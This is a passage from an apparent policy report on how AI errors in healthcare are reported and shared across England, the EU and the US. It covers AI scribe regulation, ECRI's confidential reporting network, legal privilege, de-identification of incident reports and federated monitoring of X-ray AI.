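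The *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings* covers 761 responses to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the MHRA set up. The responses suggested that some health professionals did not know that Yellow Card covers AI devices. Professionals also blamed workload for the under-reporting of safety incidents in general. Privacy does not appear among the obstacles to reporting in that part of the summary. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, so they don't show how many reports each obstacle prevents.

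Respondents also worried about liability. The law firm Browne Jacobson's summary, *AI in healthcare*, reports that 77% to 88% of them, depending on the group, thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. English hospitals therefore share some of the uncertainty of American ones, even though English doctors are better protected from paying claims themselves.

### Most scribes are no longer devices

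Until July 2026, NHS advice treated many AI scribes as medical devices. According to version 2 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a product that used generative AI to summarise a consultation would probably qualify. NHS England required at least Class I registration, the lowest-risk category, for its register of scribe suppliers. In the guidance, NHS England asked hospitals to report concerns about devices through Yellow Card, and any safety concerns through the local systems that feed LFPSE.

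The MHRA took a different view on July 29, 2026. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe intended only to transcribe or summarise a conversation for a clinician to check is not a medical device in Great Britain, but one that suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself is. The manufacturer's marketing can also determine whether a scribe is a device. In two of the MHRA's examples, the scribes work identically, but one is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

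The man's scribe would therefore probably not be a device in England, and its vendor would have no duty under device law to report the missing allergy. It is less clear whether hospital staff should use Yellow Card, because the MHRA's guidance does not cover products that are not devices. They could still report the error to LFPSE.

The Royal College of Physicians has objected to the change, warning in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that weaker oversight will make risks harder to identify and leave clinicians and hospitals with more of the responsibility. The college is right about responsibility, because a vendor outside device law has fewer legal duties. It is less clear how much oversight hospitals have lost. Manufacturers declare their own products to be Class I, and the National Commission concluded that this leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks, according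 to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The MHRA's search also found no scribe reports, despite the earlier advice that many scribes were devices.

NHS England issued version 3 of its guidance on the day of the change. In a letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA asked boards to make sure that staff understand how to report incidents. They also asked boards to have contracts that let them monitor a scribe's performance, audit the vendor's compliance and deal with risks when the vendor updates its AI model. These are many of the terms that an American hospital would have to negotiate without such backing. But the letter is addressed to hospitals, so a vendor can still refuse these terms.

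#### Errors that patients notice

Patients find some of the errors that clinicians miss. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. In one, an AI scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient was wrongly told that they had nerve damage of the kind seen in multiple sclerosis. In another, the scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

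The health service in England uses 27 AI scribes, so an error report that doesn't name the product is of limited use to other hospitals. A patient may not know which scribe wrote the note. If the patient complains to a watchdog, someone at the hospital still has to identify the product and record the error.

In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended improving Yellow Card and reporting more regularly on how AI devices perform (*Recommendations for a future regulatory framework*, 2026). The government had not yet responded when it published the recommendations. Better reporting on devices would not by itself help with scribes that the MHRA does not regulate.

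### England's protected investigations

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates selected safety problems across the NHS in England. On August 6, 2026, it announced an investigation of AI scribes in hospitals, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS*. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* reports that hospitals are adopting scribes quickly, while national work has focused more on efficiency than safety. HSSIB also saw signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents were not mature enough to give confidence that new risks were being identified. It expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

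HSSIB can offer witnesses more protection than a hospital can. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, HSSIB and people connected with it generally may not disclose unpublished material they hold for an investigation, and doing so knowingly or recklessly can be an offence. Exceptions include a serious and continuing risk to patients. The High Court can also order disclosure, but it must weigh the interests of justice against the harm to future investigations. HSSIB's reports do not assign blame, and courts generally cannot use them to decide who is liable.

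An HSSIB investigation would suit the case of the missing allergy. The doctor could tell HSSIB that he signed the note unread at the end of an overbooked clinic, and HSSIB could publish that fact without naming him. Other hospitals would learn how the software and the doctor had failed together, an account that US privilege makes difficult to share.

The protection covers only what HSSIB holds, not the hospital's own copy of the transcript or the incident report. England has no general privilege for incident reports, so a patient's lawyer can often obtain them. HSSIB also investigates only a small number of subjects, and the scribe investigation concentrates on acute hospital care for adults. A GP who notices an error would still have to rely on LFPSE or Yellow Card.

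English hospitals also have trouble sharing what they know about ordinary software, so this problem can arise without AI, HIPAA or American lawsuits. In May 2026 HSSIB reported in *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* that lessons about electronic prescribing systems often spread through informal networks and may not reach every hospital. Many hospitals also lacked the resources or skills to assess the systems' risks.

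### What European privacy law permits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception, Article 9(2)(i), covers uses that are necessary in the public interest for public health, including to ensure high standards of safety in health care and medical devices. This exception does not require the patient's consent, but EU or national law must authorise the use and include safeguards, such as a duty of professional secrecy. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

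For fracture software, the law on device reporting can provide that authority. The exception in Article 9(2)(i) also mentions the safety of health care in general, so it can cover more than devices, whereas HIPAA's permission is limited to FDA-regulated products. A hospital could in principle use the exception to report a scribe's error, if another law authorised the report. The exception does not by itself entitle the hospital to send the man's recording to all the vendor's other customers.

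A hospital can also share an anonymous account, because the GDPR does not cover information that no longer identifies anyone. Replacing the man's name with a code is not usually enough, since the hospital can still trace the code to him.

The public may accept the sharing of anonymous data about AI errors. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Research Engagement Report* describes discussions in which young people supported learning from these errors as long as it did not give more people access to identifiable data. Only 11 young people took part, so this is weak evidence of what patients in general think.

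#### Deleting the evidence in England

English hospitals can lose the evidence of a scribe's error just as American ones can. NHS England's privacy guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, allows a hospital to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has approved the summary. A hospital may keep them longer if it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A hospital that did not keep them longer would probably have deleted the man's recording by the time he reacted to amoxicillin three weeks later.

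Patients have the right to ask for a copy of the recording and transcript while these still exist, and the guidance tells hospitals to pause deletion once they receive such a request. A patient who notices a mistake in a letter could therefore preserve the evidence, but only if they ask before the hospital deletes it.

### How the EU handles device reports

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities. These include malfunctions, declines in performance, inadequate instructions and errors caused by a confusing design, if any of these led or might have led to death or a serious decline in someone's health. Manufacturers usually have 15 days to report, but the limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

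The MDR calls for member states to encourage reports from clinicians and patients, but does not itself require hospitals to report. Some countries have added their own reporting duties. As in the United States, a manufacturer may therefore depend on a hospital to tell it about a missed fracture.

The MDR goes further than the FDA's Part 803 on gradual failures. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if it could significantly change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. For example, if fracture software normally misses one fracture in ten and an update raises this to two in ten, the manufacturer might have to report the change even if no patient suffered serious harm. But it would first have to find out about the extra misses, and hospitals may have attributed them to their doctors.

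#### What the public can see

In May 2025, the public could not access incident reports in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026). Each country kept its own safety data. Germany and France published lists of corrective actions or recalls, but only in their own languages.

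On May 28, 2026, four of EUDAMED's six modules became mandatory. They cover companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance, but not incidents. Once the incident module is in use, the MDR guarantees public access to field safety notices, in which manufacturers warn users about a problem and explain how they will correct it. It guarantees only an "appropriate" level of public access to incident reports.

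A hospital in Spain may therefore hear nothing about an AI error in Denmark unless the manufacturer decides to take corrective action. A hospital in the United States could at least search for a report in MAUDE, the FDA's database. Patient privacy is a poor explanation for this difference, since the FDA publishes individual reports after removing identifying details.

### Article 73 of the AI Act

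Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. For AI medical devices, however, the duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because manufacturers already have to report physical harm under the MDR.

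A single missed fracture would therefore not normally require a report under Article 73. But if the software missed far more fractures in one ethnic group, the manufacturer might have to report this as discrimination. The duty could be valuable, but finding such a pattern requires ethnicity data that a hospital may not have.

Article 73 would probably not apply to a scribe that only drafts notes. The Act treats a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, and it has a separate list of other high-risk uses, which does not include writing up a consultation.

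The Article 73 reporting duty has not yet begun for medical devices. The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it should have no practical effect on device manufacturers before then. A lack of Article 73 reports about medical devices is therefore not evidence that the devices are safe or that hospitals are hiding errors.

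### The review of three jurisdictions

A direct comparison between countries would be the best test of an explanation specific to the United States. In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) published a plan to compare reports on AI devices in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. They expected to find few reports, especially about indirect harm.

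Of the three databases, the American and Australian ones contain incident reports, while the British one contains field safety notices. A low British count could therefore mean that few incidents led to corrective action, rather than that few were reported. The Australian database had no search term for AI, so the researchers planned to search for "software" and pick out the AI devices by hand.

Kale and colleagues expected to finish the analysis in August 2024. The 2026 article by Ong and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the plan, describes the review's difficulties but does not give its counts. It also lists the EU, not the United Kingdom, as the third jurisdiction. It therefore cannot show whether staff in one jurisdiction report AI errors more often than staff in another.

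Their account explains why counting is so difficult. Most databases did not label AI devices, and the same product could have different names in different countries. The team tried to sort the reports with software, but it was not accurate enough. They compared the result to driving in severe fog, when a driver can see enough to avoid a truck but not smaller hazards.

Even a perfect search finds only what people have reported. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, identified 244 standalone AI devices in US product categories that had no adverse event reports or recalls. Nine of these devices detect fractures. Fracture software is known to miss fractures, so most likely nobody reported the misses.

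### Which gaps recur

| Gap | United States | England | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few reports of AI errors | Yes, in Pennsylvania and at the VA | Yes for scribes in Yellow Card in 2025; too little data on LFPSE | Too little data |
| Scribes that only draft notes fall outside device reporting | Probably | Yes, since July 2026 | Depends on how the device law applies to the product |
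| Databases make AI devices hard to identify | Yes, although the FDA keeps a separate list | Yes | Yes |
| The public cannot read individual device reports | No | Yes | Yes |
| Device law does not require manufacturers to report gradual loss of accuracy | Yes | Too little data | No, if the change is large enough |

The MHRA found no Yellow Card reports about scribes, even though HIPAA does not apply in England and doctors there have less to fear from the cost of a lawsuit. This suggests that American conditions alone do not explain the shortage of reports. Reports may be scarce in both countries because clinicians see errors as routine or do not know where to report them. Fear may still play a part, because English doctors can face complaints and professional discipline.

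The evidence from England is limited to one search of one voluntary scheme, done when many GPs were new to scribes. LFPSE would provide a better test because it accepts any safety event and receives reports from hospitals' own systems. If NHS England searched LFPSE for the names of the 27 scribes as well as for "AI", it could count the errors that staff had linked to a product.

Too little information is public in the EU to tell whether hospitals report few AI errors or authorities receive many reports and publish almost none. National authorities could settle this by publishing the number of incident reports for each AI device, without identifying any patient.

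## ECRI's confidential network for AI errors

In October 2023 President Biden ordered HHS to create a national programme for learning from clinical AI errors. His successor revoked the order 15 months later. The closest substitute is now a private network run by ECRI, an independent patient safety non-profit. Reporting is voluntary, and ECRI promises confidentiality to those who report. The network is therefore a partial test of whether hospitals would report more AI errors if they could do so confidentially.

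### The federal plan and its repeal

The order gave HHS 365 days to set up the programme in partnership with PSOs. HHS had to develop a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI and write specifications for a central repository of incidents that harmed patients, caregivers or others. The programme would then analyse the data and send recommendations to providers.

This design was sensible because hospitals would have reported through PSOs, which federal law already protects, and shared definitions would have let analysts combine reports from different PSOs. But the order described the repository as a record of incidents that cause harm, so it might have left out near misses.

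HHS missed the deadline for the programme. AHRQ, the HHS agency that oversees PSOs, published a notice, *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program* (2024), inviting the public to a meeting on November 15, 2024, about two weeks after the deadline, to discuss how to implement it. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025), another order three days later directed officials to review everything done under the rescinded one, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with American dominance in AI.

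PSOs survived because they exist under the 2005 Act, and they can still collect reports about AI, but they no longer have a federal mandate to collect them in a common way. HHS OIG's issue brief *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) describes other barriers that keep the PSO programme from making national progress against patient harm.

A federal grant scheme for research on AI and healthcare safety also outlasted the order, but only briefly. AHRQ's *Examining the Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Healthcare Safety (R18)* (2024) opened in July 2024 and closed early, in March 2026. AHRQ's current list of AI research priorities includes transparent models and ways to validate AI in care, but not the collection of incidents.

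### What happens to a report

ECRI has collected reports of problems with medical devices and other health technology since 1972. ECRI (2026) announced on August 25 that it had extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI.

Health systems, other providers and individual clinicians can report for free. They can report problems with AI tools as well as with AI-enabled devices, so the doctor who treated the man with the penicillin allergy would not need to work out whether the scribe is a device. A pharmacist who noticed the missing allergy before the man took amoxicillin could report it too. The announcement does not mention patients, although they sometimes find errors that clinicians have missed.

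An older form, ECRI's *Report a Device Problem*, asks the reporter to describe the hazard or problem in detail in a text box. Free text suits errors that fit no standard category, but a reporter can easily leave out the software version. ECRI also has a short guide that explains how to tell whether a device uses AI and what kinds of events to report. Like Duke's flag, the guide mainly helps people who already suspect the software.

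According to ECRI and its *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem* page, a report then goes through these steps:

1. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate it.
2. They tell the person who submitted it what they found.
3. If they believe that a specific device hazard exists, they notify the manufacturer and encourage it to fix the problem.
4. They add the report to ECRI's databases and may publish an alert. ECRI also sends hazard reports, with recommended actions, to manufacturers, providers and regulators.

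ECRI can encourage a manufacturer to act but cannot force it to, and it has no legal power to demand a vendor's logs. If the scribe's vendor has deleted the recording, ECRI's engineers will find it as hard as the hospital does to prove what the man said. The engineers could still run scripted consultations through the same product to see whether it omits allergies again.

Other hospitals need to know which product failed, but ECRI's best-known public reports do not include that information. ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), which draws partly on the network's reports, leaves out problems with specific models or suppliers. Its top hazard was the misuse of AI chatbots. That warning is useful, but it would not lead a hospital to check a particular version of its AI scribe. That detail would have to come from an alert or a hazard report. ECRI keeps some of its material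 on a member-only website, so hospitals that are not members may learn less.

### What the promise of confidentiality covers

ECRI promises on its older form that "All reports are kept strictly confidential". In its 2026 announcement, ECRI calls the network a confidential channel but does not claim legal privilege for it. This matters in a lawsuit because a private promise of confidentiality usually does not defeat a subpoena.

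ECRI also runs a PSO with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which it acquired in 2020. That PSO has gathered more than 8 million reports. The network is a separate programme, so a report written only for the network would probably not be privileged under the 2005 Act. A patient's lawyer could try to get the report from the hospital or ECRI, but would first have to find out that it exists, and a judge could limit who sees it. State law might protect some reports.

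| | Problem Reporting Network | ECRI's PSO |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report? | Any provider, health system or clinician | Providers that work with the PSO |
| What keeps the report confidential? | ECRI's promise | Federal law |
| Could a patient's lawyer obtain it? | Probably, if the lawyer learns of it | Generally no |
| Can it identify the patient? | Only if the patient authorises it or ECRI is the hospital's business associate | Yes, if the PSO needs that information |
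| Who can learn from it? | The reporter, the manufacturer, other providers and regulators | Mostly the hospital itself; others receive lessons that identify nobody |

A hospital that has no agreement with ECRI should de-identify its account before sending it to the network. It must also leave its PSO analysis out of the report, because including its safety committee's findings could violate the 2005 Act.

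A gag clause could also restrict reports to the network. These reports do not get the strongest protection under the communications condition because the network is not a government agency, an accreditation organization or a PSO. A hospital with a standalone scribe would need to check its contract before naming the product to ECRI.

The safest course is to write two accounts. The hospital could send its PSO the full analysis, and send the network a few de-identified sentences stating the product, the version and the fact that the allergy was in the transcript but not in the draft. This is more work than one form, and many hospitals will probably not bother.

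ECRI runs both a PSO and the confidential network, so it is in a good position to measure how much legal protection matters. If the same hospitals send many AI reports to the PSO and almost none to the network, fear of lawsuits is probably part of the reason. If they send few to either, stronger legal protection is unlikely to help much.

### The survey of 124 people

ECRI published survey results with its announcement. Most of the 124 respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one percent said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% said they had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Respondents encountered ambient scribes most often (37%), followed by decision support built into health records (31%) and chatbots or clinical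 assistants based on language models (31%).

These percentages represent only about 38 respondents who had seen an output they thought was wrong and about 11 who knew of an error that reached a patient or a decision. Even if the sample were random, the 31% could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction. ECRI does not describe the sample as random, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer.

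The survey also cannot give an error rate, because a respondent whose hospital had found 500 faulty notes would count the same as one who had seen a single false alarm. Some of the outputs may have been correct, since the question was about what respondents believed.

It is good evidence for the more modest claim that some safety leaders know of AI errors that affected care, but the VA's investigators found no mention of AI in its incident system. The two groups differ in many ways, but people may remember AI errors when someone asks about them directly, even if nobody filed a report.

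The most important result may be that 35% of respondents were unsure whether they had encountered an AI error, even though they are supposed to know what goes wrong in their hospitals. Some may not use the tools themselves. But the result fits the view that hospitals often fail to recognise AI errors, and promising confidentiality does not fix that.

ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* reports that only 7% of attendees at an ECRI webinar knew of a case where AI could have contributed to an incident at their facility that caused or might have caused harm. This is close to the survey's 9%, although the questions were different and the attendees had chosen to watch a session about the risks of AI.

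The announcement does not cover whether the 38 people reported the errors they had seen. ECRI could ask them what they did and why. If many had wanted to report an error but a lawyer or a contract had stopped them, that would be the most direct evidence yet that confidentiality is a serious obstacle.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

ECRI's network closely resembles what the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) had recommended a year earlier, in joint guidance announced on September 17, 2025 (CHAI, 2025). The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and CHAI develops advice on AI with health systems, technology companies and patient groups.

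The fifth of seven elements in Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* is "voluntary, blinded reporting" of safety events involving AI. The guidance recommends that hospitals report in confidence to an independent organization that can share the lessons with others. *Blinded* seems to mean that the people who receive these lessons cannot identify the patient or the hospital. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in JAMA, summarises the recommendation as "confidential, deidentified reporting".

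The guidance gives three examples of how AI might contribute to an event: an unsafe recommendation, a major loss of performance after an update, and biased output. Hospitals should record near misses and harm from these causes in their own incident systems and, where appropriate, send de-identified details to a PSO or another existing channel. If the tool is a regulated device, they should also use the FDA's channels. A designated person should be responsible for the safety of AI.

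Including lost performance is valuable because the FDA's reporting rules cover individual events. A hospital that noticed its fracture software missing more breaks after an update could report the trend under this guidance, even if it could not identify a seriously injured patient.

The Joint Commission and CHAI prefer voluntary reporting because they think it reduces the risk of a "stifling regulatory burden" on innovation. That may be true, but they offer no evidence that hospitals will voluntarily report enough errors, and past reporting is not encouraging. The HHS inspector general found that hospitals voluntarily reported few of the harm events they had recorded, not counting reports to PSOs.

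The guidance also gives scribes too little attention. It covers documentation tools, but advises hospitals to monitor tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks". A signed note that omits an allergy will inform the next doctor's decision, so a hospital that followed this advice literally could check its scribe too rarely.

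#### Certification

In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for US hospitals and health systems, based on this work. It covers how they use AI, not the quality of any product. According to 24x7 Magazine, the standards cover five areas: governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring of safety and performance, and transparency and training.

Blinded reporting was a separate element of the guidance but is not one of these five areas. The detailed standards may include it under monitoring. If they do not, a hospital could earn the certificate without reporting an AI error to anyone outside it. Requiring hospitals to have filed a report would be a mistake, since it might punish those that had nothing to report. The Joint Commission could instead ask for proof that staff know where to send a report and that the hospital's contracts allow it.

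### Candour, speed and missing numbers

A voluntary network has advantages. ECRI cannot fine a hospital or suspend a doctor's licence, so reporting to it carries less risk than reporting to a regulator. ECRI can also issue a warning as soon as its investigators are convinced, without having to prove that a product broke the law. It also welcomes reports of near misses.

Confidentiality might also help staff who are afraid of their colleagues. One of ECRI's patient safety concerns for 2026 was a "culture of blame" that discourages health workers from reporting concerns and near misses, according to HIT Consultant. A clinician in such a hospital could report to ECRI directly, but she might not be able to supply the logs without the hospital's help, and she would still be bound by HIPAA and her employer's rules.

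The reports will not be a representative sample of AI errors. Errors that nobody notices will go unreported, and an AI scribe that invents a cancer diagnosis is more likely to prompt a report than one that leaves out a dose. Hospitals with large safety teams will also probably send more reports than small clinics.

The network also lacks a denominator, the number of times people used each product. If ECRI received 40 reports about a scribe that doctors used for 8 million visits, and 10 about another that they used for 1 million, the first would have four times as many reports but half the rate, at 5 per million visits compared with 10. ECRI can still learn a lot from a single well-documented report, as long as it treats the report as a reason to test the product and not as a measure of how often the product fails.

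Another weakness is that the network depends on one organisation. ECRI decides which hazards deserve an alert and how widely to share it, and the network could shrink if ECRI ran short of money. Reports could also be split between competing channels, since PSOs and the FDA accept them too, and CHAI was planning its own Health AI Registry when it published the guidance. If three hospitals each reported the same faulty update to a different body, the pattern could go unnoticed. The cancelled federal programme could have reduced this risk with its common definitions and central repository.

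A speaker at the discussion that Healthcare Innovation covered doubted that federal policy could adapt to the technology quickly enough to work well. But a shared format for reports would not need to change with every new product, since hospitals will always need the product's name, its version and what went wrong. Mandatory reporting would not be enough either. Pennsylvania already requires hospitals to report near misses, and its officials still found very few errors that staff had attributed to AI.

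### The FDA contract and the first reports

ECRI may soon help collect some of the missing numbers. On November 18, 2026, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference in Las Vegas that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real-world use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part and wants to measure how devices perform over time. Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals.

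The FDA had already asked for public comments on this subject, and ECRI submitted comments in December 2025. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes the agency's concern that companies test many AI devices on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are poor predictors of how the devices will perform in a hospital.

Monitoring could find errors that nobody would report. If a hospital compared the output of its fracture software with each patient's final diagnosis, it would count the woman's broken wrist as a miss even if nobody had blamed the software. Because the hospital would also know how many X-rays the software had read, it could calculate the miss rate and see whether an update had raised it.

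However, the work is about AI devices, so it will probably not cover a scribe that only drafts notes. It may later cover some generative tools. The Congressional Research Service notes that in March 2026 the FDA gave a generative AI application for patients a breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up development and review.

The contract could also make some hospitals more cautious about the network. ECRI already informs regulators about hazards, and a hospital may now wonder whether its confidential report will reach the FDA. Nothing in Schabacker's remarks suggests that ECRI will hand over individual reports, but ECRI would be wise to explain in writing what it will and will not share.

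Schabacker said the network had begun to receive reports about AI. Health Data Management doesn't give the number of reports or describe any findings, but the network was less than three months old. It is too early to know whether a promise of confidentiality brings in errors that hospitals would otherwise have kept to themselves. ECRI could help answer this by asking everyone who submits a report whether the hospital also told the vendor, the FDA or a PSO, and publishing the share that told nobody else.

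## Sharing incidents without identifying patients

To explain an AI error, ECRI or any other network often needs the exact input the software received, such as one child's X-ray or the recorded conversation in which the man mentioned penicillin. That input can identify the patient, the clinician whose voice is on the recording, or the hospital, whose name may appear on the image.

Removing names is not enough, because a few ordinary details can single out one report.

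### How a few details identify a patient

Suppose a network holds 1,000 reports of AI errors. It deletes every name and description but keeps the type of hospital (4 options), the specialty (20), the patient's age band (9) and the month (12). There are 4 × 20 × 9 × 12 = 8,640 combinations. If each report were equally likely to have any of them, about 89% of the reports would be the only one with their combination.

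Someone who knows part of a patient's story can use a unique report to learn the rest. The report does not by itself reveal a name, since many patients in their thirties visit orthopaedic departments in March. But a neighbour may know that the local children's hospital missed a boy's broken arm in March. If only one report fits, the neighbour can read its other fields, which might include the boy's diagnosis. Real reports would cluster in busy specialties, so fewer than 89% would be unique. The unique ones would tend to involve unusual patients, who are the easiest to recognise.

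The network could instead use 5 specialty groups and 3 age bands, and drop the month. That leaves 60 combinations with about 17 reports in each. The neighbour can then no longer pick out the boy, but an engineer also can't see that the misses began in March, just after an update, or that they involved toddlers rather than teenagers.

Naming the product makes the groups small again. The English health service uses 27 scribe products, so the 60 combinations become 1,620, with about 0.6 reports in each. The product's name reveals little about the patient, but it narrows down which hospital sent the report. Other hospitals also need the name more than any other field.

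The network could avoid some of this by publishing several small tables. A table of 27 products by 12 months has 324 cells, with about three reports in each. It could reveal a bad update without giving anyone's age, which could go in a separate table. The network would have to check the tables together, because readers can sometimes combine them to reconstruct a report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI incident reporting in general, cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information even from data that organisations had aggregated or stripped of names.

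### Coded fields without a narrative

HIPAA's de-identification standard sets the legal minimum for American hospitals, but a network still has to decide what to collect. It can have staff choose from fixed lists instead of writing descriptions, where they might mention a patient's daughter or employer. Fixed lists also make reports easy to count.

Fixed lists work badly for errors that nobody foresaw. Fox and colleagues found scribes that wrote up telephone calls as physical examinations, and few form designers would have thought to include a code for that. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" if the categories were based on the technology of a few years ago. Updating the categories solves this but makes it harder to compare new reports with old ones.

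The choice of fields matters as much as their number, because a form can describe the fault instead of the patient. For the missing allergy, the codes might be the product, the version, "omission", "allergy", "present in transcript", "clinician signed" and "temporary harm". Another hospital would know what to test but learn almost nothing about the man. However, staff could enter "present in transcript" only after investigating, so a nurse who had just noticed the error would have to leave that field blank.

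Existing proposals for general AI incident forms differ in how they ask about the cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft template asks for the product's identity and software version, then asks an open question about what went wrong. The framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, offers more categories from the start, such as overreliance and human error. The Commission's approach has an advantage for hospitals because it leaves the cause for a later report, when someone may know it.

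### An intermediary that removes identities

In aviation, one trusted body sees the identifying details in incident reports before removing them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

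1. The reporter describes the event and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter, who can use it as proof of having filed.
4. NASA removes other identifying details and adds the account to a public database. Entries typically give the aircraft's make and model but not the airline.

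Reporters also get limited immunity. If a pilot files a report within 10 days of breaking a rule, or of becoming aware of the violation, the FAA generally waives the fine or licence suspension. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation, and the immunity does not stop a passenger from suing.

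The follow-up call is the most useful part for reports of AI failures. An analyst could ask the hospital which version of the scribe it was running and whether the allergy was in the transcript, then delete everything that identified the man. ECRI's investigators can ask similar questions. But once the intermediary has deleted the identities, it cannot ask the hospital more about the case when later reports suggest a new explanation, unless the hospital kept its own code for the case.

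Hospitals could copy the confidentiality of aviation reporting more easily than its immunity. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but a doctor may have to answer to a state licensing board, an employer and a patient's lawyer, and no single agency can promise immunity from all of them. Pilots also report mostly on their own conduct, while a doctor reports on a patient who has not agreed to it, so the intermediary needs a legal basis for receiving the patient's details.

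Any deadline would have to start when someone discovers the error, as the FAA's deadline can, because an error may not be noticed right away. The man had his reaction three weeks after the scribe left out his allergy.

### Invented cases that reproduce the fault

A hospital can also write a fictional case that triggers the same error, much as MedStar wrote scripts to test scribes. The hospital's safety team would start with the real transcript, change one detail at a time, such as the man's age, his job or the reason for his visit, and run each version through the scribe. If the scribe still omits the allergy after every detail that describes the man has been changed, the team can share the final version with anyone as a test.

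This also helps the team find the cause. If the scribe records the allergy when the patient mentions it at the start of an answer but omits it when the patient mentions it at the end, the team learns that its position matters, which the original recording alone could not have shown.

Generative software doesn't make the same mistake every time, so one run without an error proves little. If a scribe drops the allergy in 10% of runs, a hospital that runs the script 20 times has a 12% chance of seeing no error. It needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

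Images are harder to invent than conversations. Staff can rewrite a sentence and know what it means, but an artificial image of a fracture may lack the faint pattern that misled the software. Failures of AI agents, which carry out several steps with little supervision, are even harder to recreate. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what a report should contain when someone compromises an agent's security. Their list includes the agent's messages, memory, permissions and use of other software. A clinical agent might read a patient's chart, check for drug interactions and draft a prescription, and fail only because of what it read first. To reproduce that failure, a hospital would need an invented chart and a working copy of every connected system.

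Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish reproducing an incident from gathering evidence for a court. An invented case can show that a scribe is capable of omitting an allergy, but it cannot prove that the scribe omitted this man's, so the hospital still has to keep the original records.

### Analysis that stays inside each hospital

Hospitals can keep patient data on site and share only the results of an analysis. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, using two commercial AI products that read chest X-rays at two large NHS hospital groups in Britain. The X-rays came from past patients, so the study simulated live use. Software at each site ran the products and analysed the output, and only aggregate results left the site. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the monitoring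 platform.

The platform checks for unusual images and for changes in how often the AI reports each finding and how often staff accept its output. It tracks the AI's findings with a running score. If the AI is expected to report a finding in 10% of patients of a certain age and sex, a standard version of this method adds about 0.60 to the score for each positive result and subtracts about 0.10 for each negative one. The score never falls below zero. At the expected rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the score stays low. If the odds of a positive result double, the score tends to climb until it crosses an alarm limit. The researchers set the limits so that a stable product would cause a false alarm about 5% of the time.

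An alarm shows that the output has changed, but the output may still be correct. A bad winter for pneumonia would also produce more positive X-rays, and the score adjusts only for age and sex.

Luis and colleagues detected few changes in the products' output. Staff agreement with the AI stayed stable at one site and rose over three months at the other. The researchers interpret the rise as possible automation bias, which is plausible, but the staff could also have learned when the AI was reliable. Only four people took part at each site, and the study did not measure whether the AI was right.

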